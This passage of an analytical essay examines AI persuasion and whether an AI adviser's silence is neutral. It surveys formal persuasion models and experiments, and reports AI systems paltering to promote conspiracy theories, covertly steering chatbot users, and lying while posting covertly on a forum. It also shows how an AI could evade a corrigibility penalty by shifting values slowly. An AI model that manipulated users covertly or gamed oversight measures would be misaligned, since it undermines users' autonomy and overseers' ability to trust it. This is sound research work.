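The judge's choices can still change on average, because she switches abruptly from acquittal to conviction when her belief in a defendant's guilt reaches 50 percent. When that belief falls from 30 percent to zero, the prosecutor loses nothing, since the judge would have acquitted anyway. These falls offset rises to 50 percent in other cases, where she now convicts. If her response were proportional to her belief, as when a court sets damages according to the probability of fault, the prosecutor's gains and losses would cancel.

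The same equation limits how often the prosecutor can win a conviction. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least t, the conviction rate cannot exceed 0.3/t, which is 60 percent when t is 0.5 and 33 percent when t is 0.9. A listener who demands strong evidence before changing course is harder to steer in this way, even by a speaker who predicts them perfectly.

This average is the one the listener would calculate, and a better-informed speaker may calculate a different one. If the prosecutor has private grounds for being 90 percent sure that a defendant is guilty, and orders a perfect test, the prosecutor expects the judge's belief in guilt to average 90 percent afterwards. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves more generally that, roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects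 more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. A knowledgeable adviser can therefore predict which way honest evidence will move a listener, and if the adviser is right, the listener benefits.

The prosecutor's scheme also depends on knowing what the judge believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know how likely the judge thinks guilt is. If the judge believes that 25 percent of defendants are guilty, rather than 30 percent, the investigation described above raises her belief to only 44 percent, and she acquits everyone. A cautious prosecutor could order an investigation that implicates a third of innocent defendants instead of three-sevenths. That would convince the judge in either case, but it would convict about 53 percent of defendants instead of 60. A prosecutor who knew that the judge's belief was 30 percent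 could therefore convict about seven more defendants in every hundred.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework only partly fits AI advisers. Their prosecutor chooses the investigation before knowing the result and cannot hide the result afterwards, whereas an adviser that already has the facts is more like Milgrom's salesman. But advisers also suggest what to find out, as when an AI system recommends a particular scan to a patient or tells a job applicant which former employees to call. Linch counts selectively gathering true evidence as a kind of persuasion at which AI could become superhuman. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework to measure how persuasive language models are.

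### Supplying an interpretation

The listeners discussed so far know what each piece of evidence means. Little (2023) surveys formal models of persuasion but covers only fully rational listeners, who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies listeners who already have all the data but need help making sense of it.

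In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially regards every success rate as equally likely. In the example, the same rate applies to all five companies, so the chance that the sixth succeeds is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 percent. A persuader suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the early failures, so that only the last three companies count and the chance would be (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent.

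The investor adopts whichever interpretation makes the known record more probable. The true interpretation gives this run of failures and successes a probability of 1.7 percent, and the persuader's gives it 8.3 percent, so the investor adopts the false one. The persuader had the advantage of inventing it after seeing the record. If the investor is open to any interpretation, the persuader can raise the investor's estimate to 99 percent, even though the investor also knows the true interpretation.

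A story that fits the data well cannot also change the listener's mind a great deal. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with Pat, who thinks that 20 percent of managed funds are good and hears that one of them had high returns last year. Pat normally gives high returns a 35 percent chance and rejects any story that makes them less likely than that. If a broker said that only good funds ever have high returns, the chance would be only 20 percent, and Pat would find the story too good to be true. By Bayes' rule, no story can raise a belief above its starting value divided by the probability of the data under that story. The broker can therefore raise Pat's belief that the fund is good to at most 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent. That is enough to make Pat invest, but no story would have been enough if Pat had started at 10 percent.

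Prediction also helps here. Oscar, another investor, thinks that 40 percent of funds are good and that past returns reveal nothing. The broker can get both Oscar and Pat to invest by privately telling each a different story, but no single story works on both. The one that best persuades Oscar leaves Pat at 38 percent. A chatbot in private conversation can fit its story to one listener, while a newspaper columnist needs a story that suits many readers.

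Competition is a weak safeguard in this model. Two persuaders with opposite aims push the investor towards interpretations in which the record was inevitable and therefore uninformative, so the investor's estimate returns to 50 percent. An adviser who wants the investor to believe the correct figure may even do better with a false interpretation. The optimistic persuader can raise the estimate to 99 percent against a rival who insists on the true interpretation, but only to 76 percent against one who offers whatever interpretation best defends the correct figure.

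Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners do not come up with their own interpretations, and do not take into account that the persuader can fit a story to the data. They report that their main results still hold, in weaker form, when listeners are more sceptical of biased sources. A further difficulty for premise 2 is that the persuader's claim about the entrepreneur is false. An adviser limited to true statements can use this method only by offering an interpretation where the right one is unsettled, or by drawing attention to the last three companies and letting the investor supply the story.

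### Changing only the wording

The imaginary patient in the case for abstention accepted an operation when she heard the survival rate and refused it when she heard the death rate. McNeil and colleagues (1982) tested this kind of effect in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years but, as *Flipping Patients and Frames* explains, carried a slightly larger immediate risk. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living rather than of dying.

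Later work supports the finding, though not very firmly. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only survival rates, and people who saw both survival and death rates, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who saw only death rates. Giving both figures therefore does not necessarily have an effect midway between those of the two wordings. In *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020) reviewed 28 studies and concluded that framing affects treatment choice. But only seven of the seventeen studies about survival or the course of the disease measured choices, and the reviewers rated half of the fourteen randomised comparisons between groups as low quality.

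Looking for omissions doesn't protect a listener from framing, because the survival rate already implies the death rate. Expertise seems to offer little protection either, since the physicians also responded to the wording. These experiments show only that wording shifts a group's choices. Many people in each group would have chosen the same treatment either way, and an adviser would need to predict individuals well to know whom the wording would sway.

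### Whether the opposite conclusion would have been as easy

One way to judge a method of persuasion is to ask whether it would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If a method can convince anyone of anything, being convinced by it is no evidence that the claim is true. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence is the probability that the method convinces people of a claim when it is true, divided by the probability that it does so when the claim is false. If both are 95 percent, the ratio is 1 and the listener has learned nothing about whether the claim is true. If the method convinces people of false claims only 19 percent of the time, the ratio is 5.

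The selected facts about the job fail this symmetry test, because the adviser could have moved the same trusting listener to 1 percent as easily as to 99. Euclid's proof passes it. The prosecutor's investigation falls in between, because it implicates guilty defendants 7/3 times as often as innocent ones, so the judge learns something from it but not enough to improve her verdicts.

A method that passes the test may still be unreliable. A speaker who could convince people only of flattering claims would pass, since they could not convince people of just anything, but would still be a poor guide to the truth. A persuader can also fail the test and still behave well. It might be able to argue equally well for either side, but use that ability only for claims it knows to be true. Its honesty would then give listeners good reason to believe it, but its arguments would add nothing to that reason.

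*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a 2026 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, extends this worry to argument in general. Drawing on computer science, it claims that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that problems in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If highly persuasive AI-generated arguments become common, people lose much of their justification for beliefs they form through argument. The article calls this loss "undercutting defeat". An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop trusting the support for a belief, but not a reason to think the belief false. For example, someone who sees a red wall and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it no longer has good grounds for calling the wall red, although it may well be red.

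The argument assumes unreliable systems, so it doesn't directly count against one that says only true things. It still applies to the extent that such a system could argue for either side by choosing which truths to tell. A listener who knows this has reason to doubt any argument whose omissions they can't check, so sound arguments lose force along with bad ones. Arguments that a listener can check completely, such as short proofs, should keep their force. The article also warns that persuasive AI could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for arguments that support what they already want to believe. A system that argues well for any position would make those arguments easy to find.

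### What premise 2 assumes about the listener

The argument for abstention works only if premise 2 means that, with the world as it is, the persuader has truthful messages that would lead the same listener to rival conclusions. It isn't enough that people believe different things after hearing different truths, because that happens whenever anyone learns anything.

An adviser who made only true statements would have few ways to steer an ideal listener. Such a listener would know what the adviser wanted, notice every omission, have time for all the evidence, treat equivalent wordings alike and think of rival interpretations unaided. The adviser could still influence them by deciding what to investigate, but only within the limit that constrains the prosecutor. Each way a real listener falls short of this ideal gives the adviser more influence, and the three parts of the capability gap affect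 different shortcomings.

When an adviser knows more than its listener, the listener is less likely to notice what it leaves out. Car buyers know that inspection scores exist and can distrust a seller who omits one, but a patient can't distrust an adviser for omitting a treatment she has never heard of. The adviser's knowledge also gives it more interpretations to offer. Teaching the patient more about her illness would help with both problems, though the physicians' answers suggest that the wording would still affect her.

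An adviser's lead in predicting how people will respond matters most for wording and interpretation, where what works on one person may fail on another. It also makes the adviser's aim harder to discover, and a listener who doesn't know the aim can't correct for it. Listeners who all heard the same one-sided facts could compare notes and work out the aim, but they would learn much less that way if the adviser told each of them something different.

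The more facts an adviser has to offer, the smaller the share the listener has time to hear. Sending all of them doesn't solve this, because someone who receives ten thousand true facts will read only some of them, and the adviser can predict which ones.

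## What experiments show about the power of AI persuaders

No adviser yet knows how someone will react to every fact. But AI systems already produce facts faster than people can check them, and researchers have measured how this affects beliefs in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. The results are relevant to the first two premises of the argument for abstention: that a persuader can predict what a particular listener will believe after each message, and that different truthful messages would lead that listener to different beliefs.

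### AI systems against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

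The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still shifted people's views further, by about 13 points on average.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
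| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers estimated that the best individual debater moved people by 9.9 points.

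The coached debaters did as well as the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from volume, the third part of the capability gap, and not from any special insight into the listener.

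Hackenburg and colleagues think volume works by fitting more checkable claims into a conversation. Across their experimental conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, even though the AI still made about 12 claims per conversation and the reported improvement implies only four or five for the debaters.

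The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about larger donations.

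Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new £1 choice about four and a half months later.

### Volume and accuracy

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already identified volume as important. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had started out disagreeing. In a follow-up with one of the models a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

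Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points against 8.3). Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than either. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with about the same size but different later training differed by 3.5 points.

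The most persuasive systems were also less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30 percent of them wrong.

The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. An honest system might therefore be nearly as persuasive as a dishonest one. But listeners can't be relied on to notice dishonesty. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false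 had almost no relation to whether listeners thought that persuader had made things up.

### Raising and lowering the same belief

Premise 2 needs evidence that a persuader could lead the same kind of listener in opposite directions. Research on conspiracy theories provides some. Linch reports that in 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 percent for at least two months. A later project tested whether the same method could also increase belief.

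Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards to argue for or against the theory. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. About nine in ten of the theories were false, yet participants rated the arguments for them as stronger than the arguments against.

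The researchers allowed both versions to lie, and roughly a quarter of the claims they made in favour of the theories were clearly false. When the researchers told GPT-4o in a third experiment to use only accurate and truthful arguments, that share fell to 6 percent. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for one raised it by only 4.6.

Part of this drop occurred because the model failed to support the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 percent of the standard version's effect. It did this largely by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering".

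In that third experiment, two randomly chosen groups ended up about 15 points apart after conversations that contained few clear falsehoods. This is good evidence for premise 2, but some false claims remained, and people may be unusually easy to persuade on a question they chose because they were unsure about it. The truth also made a difference, since the same instruction weakened one side's case far more than the other's. Even without the instruction, large changes of mind were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first experiment, 16 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for the theory.

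After the first experiment, a second AI corrected the false claims in a further conversation, and belief in the theories fell below its starting level. Paltering may be harder to correct, because a fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find little to object to. Some systems also resist instructions to mislead people. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theories, it mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

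### From averages to individuals

None of these results shows that an AI decided what any particular person believes, because very different individual changes can produce the same average. Suppose that 100 people rate a proposal at 50 out of 100, talk to an AI and then rate it at 60 on average. Everyone may have moved up by 10 points, or 20 people may have risen to 100 while the other 80 did not move. The average would also be 60 if 60 people rose by 30 points and 40 fell by 20.

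An average shift does set a minimum for performative power, which counts movement in either direction, so opposite movements do not cancel:

(1/N) Σ_u |change in u| ≥ |(1/N) Σ_u change in u|

If beliefs are measured from 0 to 1, an average shift of 13 points means that performative power is at least 0.13, apart from sampling error. It can be higher because movements in opposite directions partly cancel in the average shift. In the last of the three imaginary cases, people move by an average of 26 points in one direction or the other, but the average shift is only 10 points. Even great performative power would not establish premise 1, because a speaker may move many people without knowing which of them will move.

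Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and used machine learning to find which people were easiest to persuade. They estimated how much more people would believe a theory after the AI argued for it than after the AI argued against it. The difference was about 39 points for the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 for the least persuadable. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade, while frequent users were harder. A persuader could use this kind of information to choose an audience, but premise 1 requires the persuader to know which message would produce which belief in a given person.

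The 2025 project came closer to testing that ability. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, a persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but leading commercial ones only about 0.6 points more. Giving models personal information, such as the listener's politics and reasons for their current view, added about 0.4 points.

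Choosing among drafts made the openly available models more persuasive by about as much as instructing them to concentrate on facts did. It helped the commercial models far less, and personal information helped all the systems only a little. This suggests that little of the leading 2025 systems' persuasive power came from predicting what would persuade people. But the test may understate how much prediction can help, because all the drafts at a given turn came from one model following one strategy, and the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect that a system choosing among strategies would gain more. A far better predictor might also increase the gain, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

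Even in the experiment that compared AI with expert humans, the AI did not persuade about half of the people who initially opposed a proposal. Among these initial opponents, 48 percent supported the proposal after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. The experiment did not test whether anyone could have predicted which opponents would not be persuaded.

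### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic that the persuader was ready to argue about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

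The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert version would have changed about 1 percent of the vote and the open conversation about 21 percent. The covert version's effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

One reason for the difference is that basic income came up in only 3.4 percent of conversations with the covert version. Four in ten participants in that group never encountered it, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant. But even among people who encountered the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Participants also rated the covert version as slightly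 more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not carried over into the real world. If every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) explains that being persuasive is the "easy" part, and that it is harder to get people's attention or shift a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, against $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving.

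Consistent with this account, Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that such ads failed to sway voters in the American midterm elections. Ads are a weak test of AI persuasion, though, since the 2025 project found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than written messages. The general absence of visible effects is also better evidence against enormous influence than against modest influence, which would be hard to detect in an election because there is no control group. Even with a control group and more than 2,500 people, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish a one-point change in the vote from zero.

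Linch, writing for Forethought, agrees with much of this assessment of current AI. Linch gives more weight to the lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense. But Linch thinks AI could become much more persuasive than the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon. So the disagreement is less about what AI persuaders have done so far than about how much that tells us about later ones.

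Linch argues that experiments tend to underestimate what models can do, because they lag behind the newest systems and ethical rules prevent researchers from letting a model use every means of persuasion it could. When OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's arguments, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Researchers in Zurich later had GPT-4o post covertly on the same forum, where it reached the 98th percentile at changing minds. It also lied freely, for instance by posing as a rape victim. The two percentiles measure different things, so they are only loosely comparable. An advantage gained by lying also would not show that a truthful system could do as well.

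Simon's point about attention is a strong reply to fears about elections, but it is less reassuring for someone who asks an AI system for advice. The person deciding on a job in another city has already raised the subject and wants to hear about it at length. In a side experiment that more closely resembled this case, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented social media favourably to some and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

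### How to measure control over a belief

Researchers could test a persuader's control directly by giving it targets at random. Suppose they recruit 200 people who are undecided about a policy and randomly assign half of them to each target. The system must use true statements to get 100 people to support the policy and the other 100 to oppose it. Its control over their answers is

C = P(support | target is support) − P(support | target is oppose)

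If 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second end up supporting the policy, C is 0.3. Apart from sampling error, this means the assigned target determined the answer of at least 30 percent of people. C would be 1 if everyone's answer followed the target, and 0 if the target made no difference on balance. The conspiracy experiments already used this design. On their 100-point belief scale, the gap between the two targets was about 26 points when the AI was allowed to lie and its safeguards were off, and about 15 points when it was instructed to be truthful.

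A high value of C would support premise 2 but would not show that the system had predicted how any individual would respond, because the same two speeches might work on nearly everybody. To test whether it had, the researchers could have the system write a message for each person, then send some people a message written for someone else with the same target. Any fall in C would measure how much tailoring messages to individuals had helped.

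Testing Premise 1 also requires checking the system's forecasts. For each person, the system would write several truthful messages and record its prediction of what the person would believe after each one, and after no message. The researchers would then choose at random which to send. Since each person can receive only one first message, the researchers would compare people with similar forecasts. For example, they could take everyone for whom the system predicted that message A would produce a belief 40 points higher than message B would, and compare those who received A with those who received B. A gap of about 40 points would mean that the forecasts were right on average for that group.

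Even with such a result, the system's forecasts for individuals could be far off. The researchers should compare each person's actual belief with the system's forecast for the message they received, and with a simpler forecast that adds the average shift to the person's starting belief. If the simpler forecast were just as accurate, the system would have shown no insight into how particular people respond. The researchers would also need to measure people's beliefs again months later, because most of the AI's effect in the 2026 contest had disappeared by then.

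## Whether staying silent is neutral

Premise 5 of the argument for abstention is that silence does not decide what the listener believes. Yet the adviser knows that the patient will refuse the operation if it says nothing. If sending a message while foreseeing its effect amounts to deciding what the listener believes, then so should staying silent while foreseeing the effect, and the argument gives no reason to prefer silence.

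Performative power measures how far a firm moves people from where they would be if it did nothing. A firm that does nothing therefore scores zero by definition, which doesn't show that silence is neutral. Suppose a hospital has always told patients the survival rate, and a new adviser stops doing so. Measured from the hospital's usual practice, the adviser's silence moves the patient from accepting treatment to refusing it, which is a score of 1.

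### Allowing, intending and leaving people alone

Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A defender of abstention can say that an adviser who frightens the patient into refusing has done something to her, while a silent adviser has only let her refuse. This argument is persuasive when the silent party has no special position. For example, a stranger on a train who overhears a couple planning a move has no duty to speak up.

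But suppose only the adviser in the job example knows that the employer will close the new office in three months. If it says nothing, the person moves for a job that is about to disappear. Nobody has lied to her or pressed her, and the adviser may deserve less blame than a liar would, but that doesn't settle whether her autonomy was respected. She meant to choose a lasting job but didn't, and more careful thought would not have helped, because she had no way to learn about the closure.

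Defenders can also say that the silent adviser foresees the refusal without aiming at it. That is a real difference, but an adviser who gives every patient both figures and aims at neither answer can make the same defence. And some people keep silent because of the decision they expect. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015, an obstetrician had not told a diabetic patient of a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought that women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interest. That rough prediction was enough for the obstetrician to steer the patient by saying nothing. The baby was born with severe disabilities, and the court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks.

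A better defence of silence is that it lets the patient go on weighing the operation herself, so that her conclusion reflects her own memories and worries. How much this is worth depends on who has the relevant information. If she is wondering whether she could bear to live far from her sister, she knows more about it than any adviser and loses little if the adviser stays silent. In the case of the closing office, she reasons without interference but lacks the one fact that would settle the matter.

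Silence is worth even less when someone else is ready to speak. Suppose the employer's recruiter has an AI system that sends each candidate the true facts most likely to produce the answer the recruiter wants. If the independent adviser keeps quiet, 80 percent of candidates accept when the recruiter wants them to accept, and 20 percent accept when the recruiter wants them to refuse. C, the measure of control from the previous section, is then 0.6. If the adviser tells everyone which facts the recruiter left out, the figures might become 60 and 40 percent. C would then fall to 0.2, so speaking would reduce the recruiter's control over the answer.

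The conspiracy experiments suggest that this kind of correction can work. But the second AI's corrections left people believing the theories less than they had at the start, so they did not simply restore people's original views. A defender could amend the rule so that the AI stays silent except to counter manipulation. The AI would then have to judge which other speakers are manipulators, and in politics that judgment is often part of the dispute.

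### The cafeteria that has to put the food somewhere

Economists and philosophers had much the same argument about nudges. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine the director of a school food service who finds that rearranging the food changes what children eat. She could arrange it at random, or to improve their health, raise profits or please a supplier. Imitating what the children would choose on their own sounds the most respectful, but their choices depend on the arrangement, so there may be no independent choice to imitate. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that since she cannot avoid influencing the children, she may as well do it for their benefit.

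Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010). They accept that something always shapes people's choices, but deny that this makes it harmless for another person to shape them on purpose. Pushing people towards an option by means other than rational persuasion gives them less control over their own deliberation, and their choice then partly reflects the tactics of whoever pushed them.

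Both sides have a point, because the director cannot avoid having an effect, but she can avoid choosing the arrangement for its effect, for example by putting the dishes in alphabetical order. Similarly, an adviser that says nothing still affects the patient, but whether it steers her depends on why it says nothing.

This is harder to check when the adviser has perfect foresight. A director who adopts alphabetical order may have no idea what the children will eat as a result. The adviser knows what silence will lead to in every case, so it could adopt a rule of silence wherever silence suits it. An observer who sees one silent adviser cannot tell whether it is following a principle or seeking an outcome. Many cases would provide some evidence, because an adviser that is silent on principle will also keep quiet when speaking would get it the outcome it prefers.

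### A penalty for moving people away from the silence baseline

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to turn the idea that silence is neutral into mathematics. Harms wanted to define a corrigible AI, which is one that keeps the people it works for able to direct and correct it. Such an AI must not manipulate those people, so Harms needed a measure of manipulation. The proposal compares the AI's policy, π, with a "null policy", π₀, under which the AI does nothing:

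manipulation(π) = [1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))] / sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀)) − 1

P(V|π) gives the probability that the person ends up with each possible set of values, V, if the AI follows its policy, π. P(V|π₀), the silence baseline, gives the corresponding probabilities if the AI does nothing. The function sim is 1 when the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different.

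Empowerment is how much the AI increases the person's power compared with doing nothing, and power depends on whether the world responds to what the person does. In Harms's example, servants who bring a queen her meals empower her by following her orders more reliably. If they read her face and always bring her favourite dish, whatever she orders, she eats well but has no power, because her orders make no difference.

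The AI's overall goal is then to maximise the product of the two quantities:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀))

Suppose a woman has an 80 percent chance of continuing to put her career first if the AI does nothing, and a 20 percent chance of coming to put her family first. She asks the AI about the history of philosophy, and after some good conversations the chances are even. One version of sim that Harms suggests is exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

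D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223, so sim = exp(−0.223) = 0.8

If the conversations took no power away from her, the manipulation score is 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. The conversations also cut the AI's corrigibility score by a fifth, so they would have to raise her empowerment by a quarter to make up for it. The formula gives the same result whether the AI brainwashed her or read Aristotle with her, because it depends only on where her values end up.

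Harms recognized this problem from the start, and wrote that the measure discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would approve of, even by talking about the history of philosophy. The AI might even try to make people unlearn what it had taught them. The formula is also too permissive in one respect, because it protects values but not beliefs. An adviser could reverse the patient's decision by changing the wording and incur no penalty. Extending the penalty to beliefs would fix this, but the adviser would then lose points for telling her anything she did not already know.

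A reader raised a further objection, which Harms accepted. The AI has to keep people's values close to what they would have been if it had done nothing. If a propagandist would otherwise have changed those values, the AI loses points for protecting people from the propagandist, even when they ask it to. It might also make the propagandist's changes itself. Harms had noticed another odd consequence of the long-run baseline. People would presumably scrap an AI that did nothing and build another. If that second AI would have changed their values, the first has a reason to make the same changes.

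The fault is familiar from work on robots. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* quotes a 2016 discussion by Dario Amodei and colleagues of robots penalized for any change to their surroundings. Such a robot would also resist changes made by people or nature. The article argues that a political news bot that could never change anyone's views would likewise be dysfunctional, because better facts and arguments ought to persuade.

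Harms's preferred repair is to shorten the comparison. The AI would compare the person's values with what they would be if it did nothing for the next minute, instead of what they would be if it had never acted. It could then build someone a defence against propaganda, since a minute's pause would hardly alter their values. But the shorter baseline does little to prevent gradual change. With exp(−D), moving a person's chance of holding some value from 50 to 80 percent in one step lowers the score by about 18 percent. Moving it in 300 steps of a tenth of a percentage point, with a new baseline each time, lowers the score by less than a tenth of one percent in total, so an AI that worked slowly could lead someone to almost any values.

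Another reader suggested that each instruction should permit an ordinary amount of influence. A request to learn philosophy would let the AI change the person about as much as philosophy lessons usually do, and the AI would check with the person before going further. Harms liked the idea but worried about how the AI might use the influence it was allowed. For instance, if a propagandist offered resources to any AI that instilled certain values in its users, the AI might instill those values to get the resources. Harms later withdrew the whole formalism because a separate mistake in its definition of power could have rewarded an AI for ruining the world. Correcting that mistake would not fix the problem with the baseline.

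### When offering reasons is disrespectful

Even if silence is not neutral, it may sometimes be the more respectful choice. George Tsai makes a case for this in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), arguing that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, even though philosophers usually treat it as the model of respectful influence. This can happen when the speaker acts for the listener's good out of distrust in her ability to find or weigh the reasons herself. Giving her reasons can convey that distrust, and it can intrude on her thinking by supplying the reasons before she has worked through the question herself.

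This describes a superhuman adviser rather well. Suppose the person with the job offer has set aside a weekend to think about it. On Friday evening the adviser sends her a complete, accurate and fair list of considerations, including several she would have reached by Sunday. She has still lost the chance to work out for herself what matters to her about the move, and no later message can give it back. The adviser's distrust may be well founded, since the adviser can predict which considerations she would have missed, but Tsai's argument does not depend on the distrust being wrong.

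In a 2017 reply, Ryan Davis agreed that offering reasons can be objectionable but disputed Tsai's explanation of why. Other replies limit how much silence the argument supports. The argument has little force once the listener has asked for help, because answering a question is hardly an intrusion. It also applies mainly to timing, so an adviser that waited until Sunday, or asked whether she wanted the list yet, would avoid most of the problem. And distrust can lead a speaker to withhold reasons as easily as to offer them. The obstetrician in the Montgomery case kept quiet because she expected patients to overreact, which shows at least as little trust in their judgment as Tsai's persuader shows.

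Tsai's worry is sharper in politics. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall assumes that people hold many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their place among family and friends, but pride themselves on having reached those beliefs through evidence. For example, one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but that person may lose friends over the wrong opinion. A persuader who ignores these personal reasons is insensitive, and one who mentions them is rude, because mentioning them implies that the listener did not reason their way to the belief. A tactful persuader works around the reasons without mentioning them, perhaps by finding a messenger from the listener's church, but Marshall thinks this treats the reasons as a means of controlling the listener.

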